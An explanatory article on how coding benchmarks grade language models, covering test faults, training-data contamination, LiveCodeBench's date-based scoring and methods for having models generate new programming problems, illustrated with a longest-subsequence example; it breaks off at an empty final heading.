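# Coding benchmarks built from fresh or model-written problems, and how their tests and answers are checked

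## How is a coding model tested, and what does contamination do to the test?

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems that researchers use to compare language models. For each problem, the model reads a task description and writes a program, and a grading script runs that program on prepared inputs. The score is the share of problems for which every output is correct.

Such a score can be wrong for two reasons. The tests may be faulty, so that wrong programs pass or correct ones fail. Or the model may have seen the problems before, because language models learn from huge collections of public text and code that often end up including benchmark problems and their solutions. Much recent work avoids this by using fresh problems, but these need new tests that nobody has tried out yet.

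Researchers used to score generated code by how closely its text resembled a known solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues argued against this method because very different programs can do the same job, and their model's wrong programs often resembled the known solution more closely than its working ones did. They scored code by running it instead, and most coding benchmarks since have done the same.

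### The parts of a test-graded problem

Many benchmark problems come from programming contests or imitate them. For example, a problem's *statement* might be "Given a list of 1 to 200,000 whole numbers, find the length of the longest non-decreasing subsequence." A subsequence is what remains after deleting zero or more numbers without reordering the rest. Non-decreasing means that no number is smaller than the one before it. For the list 3 1 2 2, the answer is 3, because deleting the 3 leaves 1 2 2.

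One or two *sample cases*, inputs with their correct outputs, follow the problem statement, and the solver can see them. The *hidden tests*, which the solver never sees, decide the result. Their expected outputs usually come from a *reference solution*, a program whose outputs the graders treat as correct. Problems also limit time and memory. A typical contest problem reprinted in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) allows 2 seconds and 256 megabytes.

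The time limit means that a program must use an efficient method as well as give correct answers. Trying every possible subsequence would solve the example, but a list of n numbers has 2^n subsequences, which is about a million for 20 numbers and far too many to try for 200,000. Comparing each number with all the earlier ones takes about 20 billion comparisons for a list of 200,000, still too many for two seconds.

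A faster method goes through the list once and keeps, for every length reached so far, the smallest number that can end a subsequence of that length. Each new number replaces the first kept value larger than it, or goes on the end if there is none. On 3 1 2 2, the kept values are 3, then 1, then 1 2, then 1 2 2, and the answer is their final count, three. Repeated halving finds each number's place in at most 18 steps, so the whole list takes fewer than four million steps.

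Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, set out how a contest judge turns all this into a verdict. A program is accepted only if it gets every test right within the limits. Otherwise the verdict is wrong answer, time or memory limit exceeded, or runtime error, and there is no partial credit. Two helper programs support the judge:

- A *validator* rejects test inputs that break the stated limits, such as an empty list in the subsequence problem.
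- A *checker* decides whether an output is acceptable where several answers are right. The length of the longest subsequence is a single number, so plain comparison will do. Had the problem asked for the subsequence itself, the list 2 1 3 would have two right answers, 2 3 and 1 3, and the judge would need a checker to pass both.

The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. A model may write a different program on each run, so testers often draw several and average. Chen and colleagues draw n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and estimate the chance that at least one of k programs would pass:

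$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then average over all problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The score depends heavily on k. Their 2021 model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% when at least one of 100 samples had to pass.

### How tests go wrong

Suppose a model misreads the subsequence problem and requires strictly increasing values, each larger than the one before. The fast method changes only slightly, with a new number now replacing the first kept value that is larger *or equal*. On 3 1 2 2, this program prints 2.

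| Test input | Correct answer | Output of the strict program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 1 4 2 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 3 2 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 5 1 2 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 1 2 2 | 3 | 2 |

The strict program passes every test without repeated values and some with them, such as 5 5 1 2 3, where the repeated value is outside the longest subsequence. The judge accepts the program unless the tests include a case like 3 1 2 2.

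The *false-accept rate* of a set of tests is the share of wrong programs that pass all of them. The *false-reject rate* is the share of correct programs that fail at least one. Take 100 programs for the subsequence problem, 60 correct and 40 wrong, with 10 strict programs among the wrong ones. If the tests catch every mistake except the strict one, the false-accept rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Now let an empty list slip into the tests, and let 6 of the 60 correct programs crash on it, as they may, since the statement rules that input out. The false-reject rate is then 10%. In general, if p is the true share of correct programs, a the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate, then

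$$\text{measured share} = p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

which here gives 0.54 + 0.10, or 64% where the truth is 60%. The two faults partly cancel, so a believable total is weak evidence that the tests are sound.

False accepts happen even on the official tests of serious contests. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that earned full marks on a USA Computing Olympiad problem even though the running time of one loop grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. No official test had a large enough group to expose this, but an input that put all 200,000 cows into one group pushed the program over the time limit. Codeforces, a contest website, awards points to competitors who find an input that breaks a rival's accepted program, which it calls a hack. In *Codehacks*, Hort and Moonen counted 393,382 successful hacks on the site, and these caused wrong answers more than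 three times as often as they caused programs to exceed the time limit. Thin test sets also inflate language models' scores. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the graders used more of the available tests.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that ask for a repair to a real Python project, provides a well-documented case of false rejects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. The audit covered only tasks on which a model had struggled, so the percentage does not apply to the rest of the benchmark. The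 flawed tasks still number about 82, or 16% of all 500.

The papers use conflicting names for these errors, and the terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid the confusion. Zhou and colleagues call an accepted wrong program a false positive, while Hort and Moonen call it a false negative because a bug went undetected. *AetherCode* (2025) reports the complements, the share of correct programs that pass and the share of wrong programs that fail. The "false positive rate" in the AlphaCode paper has a different denominator. Li and colleagues picked 50 problems that their model had solved and checked one accepted program for each by hand, so their rate is a share of *accepted* programs rather than of wrong programs. In the example above, that share would be 10 out of 64, about 16%, where the false-accept rate is 25%.

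### When the model has seen the problem

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark problem, its solution or a close equivalent in a model's training data. To avoid it, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand in 2021, because GitHub, the main source of their training code, held more than ten public repositories of solutions to Codeforces problems. Writing problems by hand protects them only until they are published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists how published problems get into training data: web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the solutions, collections of practice questions for fine-tuning include similar items, and some developers deliberately add benchmark items to raise a score.

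Contamination comes in three grades, which the subsequence problem can illustrate.

- **Exact copy.** The training data contain the statement word for word, perhaps with a solution underneath.
- **Rephrased copy.** A weather station logs one temperature a day. Strike out as few days as possible so that the remaining temperatures never fall, and report how many days are left. This is the same problem in other words.
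- **Same-solution problem.** Parcels arrive one at a time. Each goes on top of a pile whose top parcel is heavier, or starts a new pile. What is the smallest possible number of piles? The task is a different one, but the answer always equals the length of the longest non-decreasing subsequence of the weights, so the same program solves it. Weights of 3 1 2 2 need three piles.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained CodeLlama, a small open model of the time, on exact and altered copies of HumanEval. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 36.0 before this training. Its score rose to 100 after training on the exact test set, 81.1 after training on rephrased Python copies, and 48.2 after training on copies translated into C. The gain shrank as the copies became less like the original, but rephrased copies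 were still enough to make a small model look like the best in the field, well above GPT-4's score of 67.0 at the time. Because the training was deliberate and concentrated, the results show how much contamination can raise a score but are little evidence of how much it usually does.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested looser grades of contamination on Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. The researchers trained the model on duplicates of half the problems in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Exact copies raised the score by 17 points on that half and by 9 on the other. "Semantic duplicates", which teach the solution in a different wording or setting, added 2 points on the duplicated half and 7 on the other. This pattern suggests that the model learned conventions common to the benchmark's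 problems more than it memorized answers. Across the paper's experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks.

When two problems share only their logic, there is no sharp line between contamination and ordinary learning. A programmer who has solved the parcel problem and then recognises the subsequence problem has learned something real. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) counts shared logic as contamination but excludes trivial tasks such as summing a list, which are common in tutorials. That seems a sensible line, though another team could defend a different one.

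Developers usually defend against contamination by searching the training data for runs of text that also occur in the benchmark and deleting the matches. For GPT-3, a shared run of 13 words counted as a match, and for GPT-4, a shared run of 50 characters. This method catches exact copies, but it misses the weather station and the parcels because neither shares such a run with the subsequence problem. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

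A looser match finds more related tasks but also raises false alarms. Di and colleagues tuned a word-based search on hand-labelled pairs of benchmark and training tasks. It found 58% of the related pairs, but 43% of the pairs it flagged were unrelated. A method from Yang and colleagues, which uses a language model to compare the tasks, raised no false alarms but found only 17% of the related pairs. The comparison is slightly unfair to that method, because Yang and colleagues built it to catch rephrased copies, while Di and colleagues also counted tasks with shared logic as related. All such searches need the training data, which most leading developers keep private.

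Outsiders can sometimes detect contamination by prompting a model. OpenAI prompted models from three companies about SWE-bench Verified, and each reproduced details of some repairs that could only have come from training. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. Contamination can also hide a false reject. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify, and the model recalled it from a later version of the software in its written reasoning. A solver without that memory would probably have failed.

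HumanEval and MBPP are now outdated. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), leading models score 95% or more on both, and most of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmarks. Such a benchmark can mislead even about smaller questions, such as whether a technique improves a model's code. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested several of these techniques. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, some seemed to lower strong models' correctness by up to 9.94 points. On contest problems newer than all the models, no technique made a clear difference.

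Benchmark builders try to keep the problems out of the training data in two ways. Some keep adding new, dated problems to a *rolling benchmark*, as Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) do in *LiveCodeBench*. Testers can then score each model on problems newer than its *training cutoff*, the date when its developers stopped adding to its training data. Other builders have a language model write new problems along with their tests and reference solutions, often starting from an existing *seed problem*, as Zhou and colleagues do.

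## Does using only recently published problems keep a benchmark clean?

LiveCodeBench is the best-known rolling benchmark for code. Scoring models only on problems newer than their training cutoffs removes an advantage that was worth about nine points for two 2024 models. But each new generation of models has a later cutoff, so a benchmark that stops adding problems soon has none that are new to the latest models.

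### How LiveCodeBench collects and dates its problems

Jain and colleagues wrote scrapers, programs that copy the contents of web pages, for three contest websites: LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The scrapers save each problem's statement and contest date, along with tests and correct solutions where the site shows them. The process is automatic except that people adjust settings such as the difficulty limits. The team relies on the contests for quality, because thousands of participants have already worked on the problems.

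The team then drops statements with images, tasks that ask for a data structure, and problems with several valid answers, which it finds by keyword search. LiveCodeBench has no checkers, so it cannot grade problems with several valid answers fairly. Such problems are common. Jain and colleagues note that about a quarter of the problems in CodeContests, an older collection, accept more than one output. Dropping them also removes a whole style of task, the "constructive" problem, which usually asks for any object that meets some conditions and may have many valid answers. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor by a different team, labels 21% of its problems constructive.

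The team also capped the difficulty, because a problem that every model fails doesn't help distinguish between models. It took only beginner-contest problems rated 500 or lower from AtCoder, and a handful of problems from the two easiest divisions of Codeforces. The first version, which covers May 2023 to May 2024, was made up as follows.

| Website | Problems | Average tests per problem | Where the tests come from |
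|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 267 | 15.6 | The site's own tests |
| LeetCode | 235 | 19.0 | Mostly inputs from model-written programs |
| Codeforces | 9 | 11.1 | Inputs from partly automated programs |
| All | 511 | 17.0 | |

LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so the team had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs to generate inputs, then checked those inputs on solutions already known to be correct. For some recent problems, it added inputs on which LeetCode's own judge had rejected a program. Nearly half of the benchmark's human-written problems therefore depend on tests that a model helped make. Using problems from recent contests does not prevent incorrect programs from passing when the tests cover too few cases.

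To score a model, the team samples ten programs for each problem and averages their results to get pass@1, counting only problems dated after the model's training cutoff. If the developer has not published a cutoff, the team uses the model's release date instead. This is safe because training data cannot contain a problem published after the model came out, but it excludes any clean problems published between the cutoff and the release.

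### Do scores fall at the cutoff?

DeepSeek-Coder, a family of open models from 2023, had the steepest fall. Its 33-billion-parameter base version solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so each monthly score is rough, but the drop is too large to be chance. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed unusually high scores on the July and August contests and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

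DeepSeek's cutoff date is less certain than the drop in its scores. Jain and colleagues list an approximate cutoff of August 30, 2023, and a September release, while *CurveShift* (2026), a study of 66 models' LiveCodeBench results, gives November as the release month. GPT-4o is a better test because OpenAI had stated its cutoff, October 2023. Its scores also dropped on LeetCode problems published after that month.

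Two other cases are weaker evidence of contamination. Mistral's Codestral model scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the 13 months, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.5 points, so the drop could be due to chance. The later version of the paper also reports a drop for "Claude-3s" after April 2024. Contamination cannot explain this for the Claude 3 models, because Anthropic released them in March 2024 and the paper lists their cutoff as April 2023. The label may refer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an April 2024 cutoff.

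### Could something other than contamination explain the drops?

Later contests may have been harder. Jain and colleagues found that scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level over the same months, but LeetCode alone may have become harder. The different timing of the drops is better evidence against this explanation. Harder contests would lower all models' scores from the same date, whereas DeepSeek's scores fell after August 2023 and GPT-4o's after October. GPT-4-Turbo and several other models showed no drastic change in either period.

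Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, turned this comparison into a measurement. They took the LiveCodeBench problems from the 160 days before and after a model's cutoff and compared the model with a group of models whose cutoffs fall in 2025. All the problems near the older cutoff are older than the comparison models' own cutoffs, so contamination gives those models no reason to change at that date. If $s_m$ is the tested model's pass@1 and $s_c$ that of the comparison group, the estimated jump is

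$$J = (s_m - s_c)_{\text{before}} - (s_m - s_c)_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose the tested model's score falls from 50% to 36% while the comparison group's falls from 80% to 75%. The model drops 14 points, but the comparison group also drops 5, probably because the problems are harder. The jump is the remaining 9 points.

In the real data, the jump was 9.0 points for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie shuffled the problem dates, jumps this large appeared only about 2% of the time. They also tested five false cutoff dates for each model and found no clear jump at any of them. Strong comparison models' scores might fall less on harder problems than GPT-4o's, which would distort the subtraction, but that should also have produced jumps at some of the false dates.

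The nine points apply only to problems close to the cutoff. Subtracting them from a model's score on all older problems would assume that contamination is equally strong across those problems, and Zhang and Stadie found that their coding data do not support extending the figure that way.

*Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword the 400 problems in LiveCodeBench's first numbered release so that the same solutions still applied. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the later original problems than on the earlier ones, but they showed no clear drop on the reworded set. If the later problems had needed harder algorithms, the drop should have remained, because the reworded versions would have needed them too. Familiarity with the original wording explains the result better, although o4-mini may also have made some problem statements easier to follow.

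*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) ties the effect to how widely a problem had spread. It examined GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Among problems released before the models' September 2021 cutoff, the models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, even after adjusting for difficulty. Among problems released after the cutoff, GitHub presence made no detectable difference, a pattern that harder contests would not produce.

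A plain before-and-after comparison can still mislead. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on forecasting questions about events that were all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could be in the training data. Four of the five still did clearly better on the earlier half of the questions. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, and this advantage looks just like contamination. When Zhang and Stadie gave all five models the same short stretch of questions, the differences disappeared. The problem is probably smaller for programming contests, since the methods that win them change little from year to year, but it is a good reason to prefer the comparison-group estimate to a raw drop in scores.

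Level scores don't prove that a benchmark is clean, either. The reworded LiveCodeBench problems produced level scores even though the models' training data had not changed. Zhang and Stadie prove more generally that testers cannot separate contamination from skill and recent knowledge using scores and dates alone, however many questions they add.

### How well does anyone know the cutoff?

Time-window scoring compares a problem's contest date with the model's training cutoff, and the cutoff is harder to establish because a developer may publish more than one. According to *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a "reliable" knowledge cutoff of January 2025 but says its training data run to July 2025. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench ends in April 2025, so using the January date would leave about three months of clean problems, while using the July date would leave none.

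*Beyond Retrieval* also tested the cutoff dates by comparing models' scores on original contest problems with their scores on annotated versions of the same problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much lower on the annotated versions of problems from before January 4, 2025, which suggests it had memorized some of the originals. Its score didn't drop on later problems, even though its training data continued for another six months. Gemini 3 Flash, which also has a stated January 2025 cutoff, scored lower on the annotated versions in both groups. A published cutoff is therefore a rough guide to what a model has memorized. The date the training data ends is the better one to use for keeping a benchmark clean, because a problem can be in the training data even if one test shows no sign of it.

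Some published cutoff dates cover only part of a model's training. *ECP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about promoting entertainment, lists a January 2025 *pretraining* cutoff for Google's Gemma 4. Pretraining is the long first stage on general text. Developers usually follow it with further training on selected problems, which can be newer than the pretraining cutoff. When a cutoff date is vague, it helps to leave a margin of a few months after it. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash only on problems published after March 2025, two months beyond its stated cutoff.

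Even an exact cutoff guarantees only that the problem itself is new. A 2026 contest can include a task with the same solution as an exercise from 2010, just as the parcel problem matches the subsequence problem. A date filter that removes later copies of a problem leaves its older equivalents in place. It also doesn't stop a model that can search the web during the test from finding a published solution, whatever its training data contain.

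### What short windows cost

Every month that a tester cuts from the window removes problems, and a score on fewer problems is less precise. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 50% on 100 problems typically differs by about 5 points from the score on an unlimited supply of similar problems.

| Problems in the window | Standard error at a score of 50% |
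|---|---|
| 1,055 | 1.5 points |
| 511 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 80 | 5.6 points |
| 40 | 7.9 points |

The last row is close to real practice, since LiveCodeBench's published graphs of score drops use about 40 LeetCode problems for each two-month window. If two models each score near 50% on separate sets of 100 problems, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Giving both models the same problems usually narrows this margin, since they tend to fail the same hard ones, but it is still larger than most differences between adjacent models in a ranking.

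Jain and colleagues put the noise at only 1 to 1.5 points for their main comparison, which used the 349 problems from September 2023 onward. That figure looks too low, since the formula gives 2.5 points for a model scoring 30%. They estimated the noise by repeatedly drawing sets of 349 problems from the full 511. If no problem could appear twice in a set, two sets would share about two thirds of their problems on average, and a model's scores on them would agree more closely than its scores on sets of new problems. Correcting the formula for this overlap gives about 1.4 points, which fits the reported range.

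Silva and Perera compared DryRUN and CodeSIM, two methods for making a model plan and check its own code, using a date window that held just 80 problems. With GPT-5 mini, DryRUN scored 67.5% and CodeSIM 64.2%, while with Gemini 3 Flash, CodeSIM led by 5 points. Silva and Perera sensibly called the methods comparable. The error margins they reported come from three runs on the same 80 problems, so they leave out the larger uncertainty about which problems happened to fall in the window.

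The mix of difficulty can also shift. Of those 80 problems, 37 (46%) were labelled hard, compared with 123 of 511 (24%) in the first version. LiveCodeBench's team adjusts its difficulty settings between updates, which may account for part of the change. A model may therefore score lower on the newest window than on an older one only because the problems are harder. To compare two models fairly, testers need to give both the same window, starting after the later of their two cutoffs.

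### Where LiveCodeBench stands in late 2026

LiveCodeBench grew quickly at first, from 511 problems in May 2024 to 612 by August 2024. Version 6 contains 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Zhang and Stadie still used version 6 in August 2026, and *USA* (2026), a paper about training language agents, used it that September, so a newer release had apparently not replaced it.

For most current models, this leaves no clean problems. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, lists the stated cutoffs of eight models it tested in October 2026, and all eight fall after the last problem in version 6. The earliest is September 2025, for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is April 30, 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5's is June 2026. A few of the year's models are exceptions. *ECP-Bench* gives a January 2025 cutoff for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4, which leaves about three months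 of later problems for them, though the doubts about stated cutoffs apply here too.

A late-2026 model's score on version 6 therefore deserves the same caution as a score on HumanEval. Testing only on problems from the benchmark's most recent months, as *USA* did following common practice, does not help if those months also precede the model's training cutoff. The old problems are still useful for studying contamination in older models, which is how Zhang and Stadie used them.

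Jain and colleagues foresaw the shortage of new problems and proposed collecting from more websites and keeping an unpublished set for testing models submitted to them. A private set does not depend on a cutoff in the same way, but outsiders cannot inspect it for faulty tests. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers also sends the problems to those servers.

### How other rolling benchmarks refresh their tasks

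LiveCodeBench Pro draws on Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Zheng and colleagues left out LeetCode because they consider its problems easier and especially prone to contamination. They collect each problem while the contest is running, before solutions or discussions appear online, and require the host to release its full tests afterwards. Models are then graded on the same tests as human contestants, so there are no missing tests to generate, as GPT-4-Turbo had to do for LiveCodeBench.

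The set held 584 problems in April 2025, and its builders promised daily updates. In October 2026, Kadam used it with contests held after the cutoff of every model compared, which suggests but doesn't prove that the set had kept growing. But its scores come from small groups of problems. Every percentage in the original results for easy and medium problems is a multiple of 1/71, so each group probably contained 71 problems. If so, the best medium score, 53.5% for o4-mini at its high setting, has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

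LiveBench covers mathematics, reasoning and language as well as code, and its maintainers replace older questions in successive releases. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench use dated tasks to test software repair. Both start from GitHub issues (bug reports or requests) that a later change to the project resolved. An automated pipeline installs the project as it was before the change, then confirms that some of the project's tests fail without the change and pass with it. Testers can use the task dates to select problems from a particular period, as they do with contests. A benchmark with "Live" in its name may not have recent tasks, as version 6 of LiveCodeBench shows, so testers need to check the date of the newest task against the model's cutoff.

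Repositories produce new issues every day, so they are a richer source of problems than weekly contests. But a new issue in an old project is only partly new to a model that has trained on the project's code, and perhaps on earlier repairs to the same files. The tests also come from the people who wrote the accepted repair, so they can reject a different repair that works, as happened with `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified. These tasks are also unsuitable for some experiments. Silva and Perera, for example, had to exclude SWE-bench-Live because they needed human-written sample inputs and outputs, which its tasks lack.

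Even a frequently updated benchmark may have few problems newer than a recent model's training cutoff. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has 23,777 puzzles with posting dates and can add more every quarter, but only 254 date from May 2026 or later, and only 56 of those are in the set used for testing. Three of the nine tested models have June 2026 cutoffs, so even those 56 are not fully clean for them. Contest benchmarks have the same limit. At LiveCodeBench's early pace of about 40 problems a month, the five months from a June 2026 cutoff to the end of November would yield roughly 200 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

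## How do language models write new programming problems?

Contest websites publish a limited number of problems each month, so even a rolling benchmark can run short of new ones. Language models can write more, but a usable problem needs a statement, a reference solution and tests that all describe the same task. Most generators make this easier by starting from something that already exists. Some rewrite the statement of an old problem and keep its solution and tests. Others change the task or join two tasks together, which requires a new solution and new tests. Others start from working code and have the model write the statement last.

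### Retelling an old problem

Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, separate a problem's algorithm, which determines its difficulty, from its context, which doesn't. If only the context changes, the reference solution should still work and the difficulty should stay the same. Their system uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to retell problems from HumanEval and MBPP. It has four "agents", each of which is the same model with a different prompt:

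1. The *scenario proposer* starts with a few settings, such as banking and healthcare, and suggests more until the pool holds 50.
2. The *context generator* picks a setting at random and decides what each input stands for. Python functions often don't declare what kind of input they take, so the system first works this out from the values in the seed problem's tests.
3. The *prompt rewriter* retells the seed problem with these details. Chen, Pusarla and Ray had it rewrite an existing text because that is easier than composing a new one.
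4. The *validator* answers two questions: does the new text keep the original idea and facts, and does the old reference solution still fit? Unless both answers are yes, the process starts again.

People also check the results. In one example, the seed problem is to write a function that splits a string at commas or spaces and returns the words. In the retelling, the developer of a recommendation system has to split users' posts into words to find useful keywords. The new text also requires the function to preserve "each distinct word". A solver could take that to mean dropping repeated words, but the function in the seed problem keeps them.

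Slips like this are a risk whenever a model rewords a problem. *SPARK* (2026) measured how often models' rewordings kept the meaning of a coding task. The average was 96.4%, but it fell to just under 80% when the model turned instructions into questions. At the average rate, about six of HumanEval's 164 problems would change meaning. Writing a new story alters more of the text than rewording does, so it could change the meaning more often, although DyCodeEval's checks should catch some of the errors.

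With 50 settings and 50 contexts for each, a seed problem has 2,500 possible combinations. The chance that M random runs repeat one of them is about

$$1 - e^{-M(M-1)/5000}$$

which is under 2% for 10 runs and about 50% for 60. Repeating the same combination for all 164 HumanEval problems at once is practically impossible. But all 2,500 versions have the same solution, so this calculation shows only that the wording is unlikely to repeat.

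*PPM* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system with the same first author, keeps the story but changes the answer. It adds one sentence to the problem statement and matching code to the reference solution. To choose the change, PPM runs the original solution to see what type of value it returns, picks a suitable rule from a fixed table, and draws a random number to use in it. For the subsequence problem, the rule might be to add 7 to the result, so the answer for 3 1 2 2 becomes 10. PPM then recalculates the sample outputs.

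This needs no language model, and the new solution is correct as long as the old one was and the added sentence matches the added code. A fixed table doesn't guarantee that match. In the published version of PPM's table, the code for turning a decimal into a whole number is swapped with the code for turning it into text. This may be only a misprint, but a mismatch like this produces a broken problem. The tasks are also artificial, since few people would want the length of a subsequence plus seven. Chen, Pusarla and Ray later pointed out that when a method changes the task and a model scores lower, it's hard to tell whether the model is weak or the new problems are harder.

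### Changing the rules or joining two problems

In *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) use five operations to make new problems. They illustrate most of these operations with the problem of finding the longest strictly increasing subsequence.

| Operation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The setting and wording | Find the longest growth period in a series of stock prices |
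| Rule | A condition of the task | Allow equal numbers, so "increasing" becomes "non-decreasing" |
| Input scale | The size limit | Allow lists of 100,000 numbers |
| Chaining | The number of steps | Find the longest subsequence that rises and then falls |
| Fusion | The areas of knowledge involved | Combine dynamic programming with game theory |

Even changing the story can accidentally change the problem. A "growth period" sounds like an unbroken run of days, but a subsequence can skip some. For prices of 1 5 2 3, the longest increasing subsequence is 1 2 3, with length 3, while the longest unbroken rise has length 2. Unless the new statement allows skipped days, it describes a different, easier problem.

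The rule change turns the seed problem into the non-decreasing problem from the earlier example. The strict program that was wrong there is correct for the seed problem, so a model that solves the familiar seed problem instead of the new one will write that program. The test writer therefore has to know what changed and include tests for which the two problems have different answers.

A model can increase a problem's input size while barely changing its statement. With 100,000 numbers, comparing every pair is too slow, so a program needs the faster method shown earlier. Because both methods give correct answers, the change matters only if the tests include large lists and the time limit is strict.

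Chaining makes the solver combine several results. To find the longest subsequence that rises and then falls, the program calculates the lengths of the longest rise ending at each number and the longest fall starting there, adds them, and subtracts one because the peak is counted twice. In the list 1 4 2 3 2 1, taking 3 as the peak gives the rise 1 2 3 and the fall 3 2 1, for a length of 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, and no other peak gives a longer subsequence.

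Fusion moves furthest from the seed problem and is the hardest to control. For example, a fused problem might have two players take turns deleting numbers from a list until the remaining numbers never decrease from left to right. Whoever makes the last deletion wins. A program can find the winner for a short list by trying every move, but there may be no fast method for a long list, in which case the problem can't be used with large inputs.

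Zheng, Lin and colleagues collected 25,000 seed problems from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces and had a model label each with one to three skills. They used two models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to write 492 candidate problems, so that the benchmark would be less biased towards either one. They set each time limit at three times the running time of the fastest solution that passed their checks, so a correct program that takes longer than that will fail.

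Zhou and colleagues based AutoCode on how people write contest problems. They interviewed eight expert problem setters, all of whom often start from an existing problem and add, remove or change conditions. AutoCode picks a random Codeforces problem with a difficulty rating below 2200, which leaves out the hardest ones, and asks a model to change it in the same way. The model writes the new problem statement, a fast reference solution and a slow brute-force solution. AutoCode accepts the problem only if the two solutions' outputs agree.

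These changes can affect the difficulty of the subsequence problem in different ways. Adding a condition, such as that the chosen numbers can't be neighbours in the original list, makes it somewhat harder. Asking how many longest subsequences there are also takes more work. But allowing the numbers to be reordered makes the problem trivial, because any list can be sorted and the answer is always its full length.

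On average, AutoCode's problems were 334 rating points harder than their seeds. Those that experts considered novel were 498 points harder, and the rest only 108. The best problems came from moderately difficult seeds, since very hard ones left the model little room for improvement. Zhou and colleagues found that the models mostly combined known techniques and seldom wrote a problem that needed a new idea. The problems often tested specialist knowledge or complicated programming more than clever observation.

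Experts considered one of AutoCode's problems good enough for a top international contest. The solver is given a grid of 0s and 1s, in which a "portal" is a rectangle of a given size with 0s inside and 1s along its border, except at the corners, which can be either. The solver picks one rectangle and flips whole rows or columns within it. The answer is the fewest flips needed to make a portal, or −1 if this is impossible.

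The second sample case printed with this problem is wrong. The portal must have 5 rows and 4 columns, and the printed answer is 5. But flipping all nine rows and columns changes every cell twice, which has no effect. Any set of 5 flips therefore has the same effect as flipping the other 4, so the answer can never be more than 4. The correct answer is −1, because no rectangle in this grid can become a portal. AutoCode's main check compares the two programs' outputs with each other and does not test the samples printed in the statement. Zhou and colleagues list sample design among the models' weaknesses.

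Changing a condition doesn't always change the solution. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *AlgoBench*, test for this directly by requiring the seed problem's solution to fail on the new problem. They use ten fixed types of change. One makes the data change between questions, so a program can't do all its calculations in advance. Another adds a condition that defeats the obvious strategy of always taking the best-looking next step. A model then writes the statement. From 300 seed problems, they produced 1,212 candidates and applied four checks:

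| Check | Candidates removed | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| The old solution must fail | 347 | 865 |
| The new reference solution must agree with a brute-force solution | 139 | 726 |
| The statement must not be too similar to the old one | 87 | 639 |
| The new solution must be fast enough and use little enough memory | 41 | 598 |

The old solution still passed in 29% of cases. Some of these changes probably made no real difference, and in other cases the tests may have been too weak to detect it. Other generators may well produce similar problems and keep them if they don't run the old solution.

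### Steering novelty and difficulty

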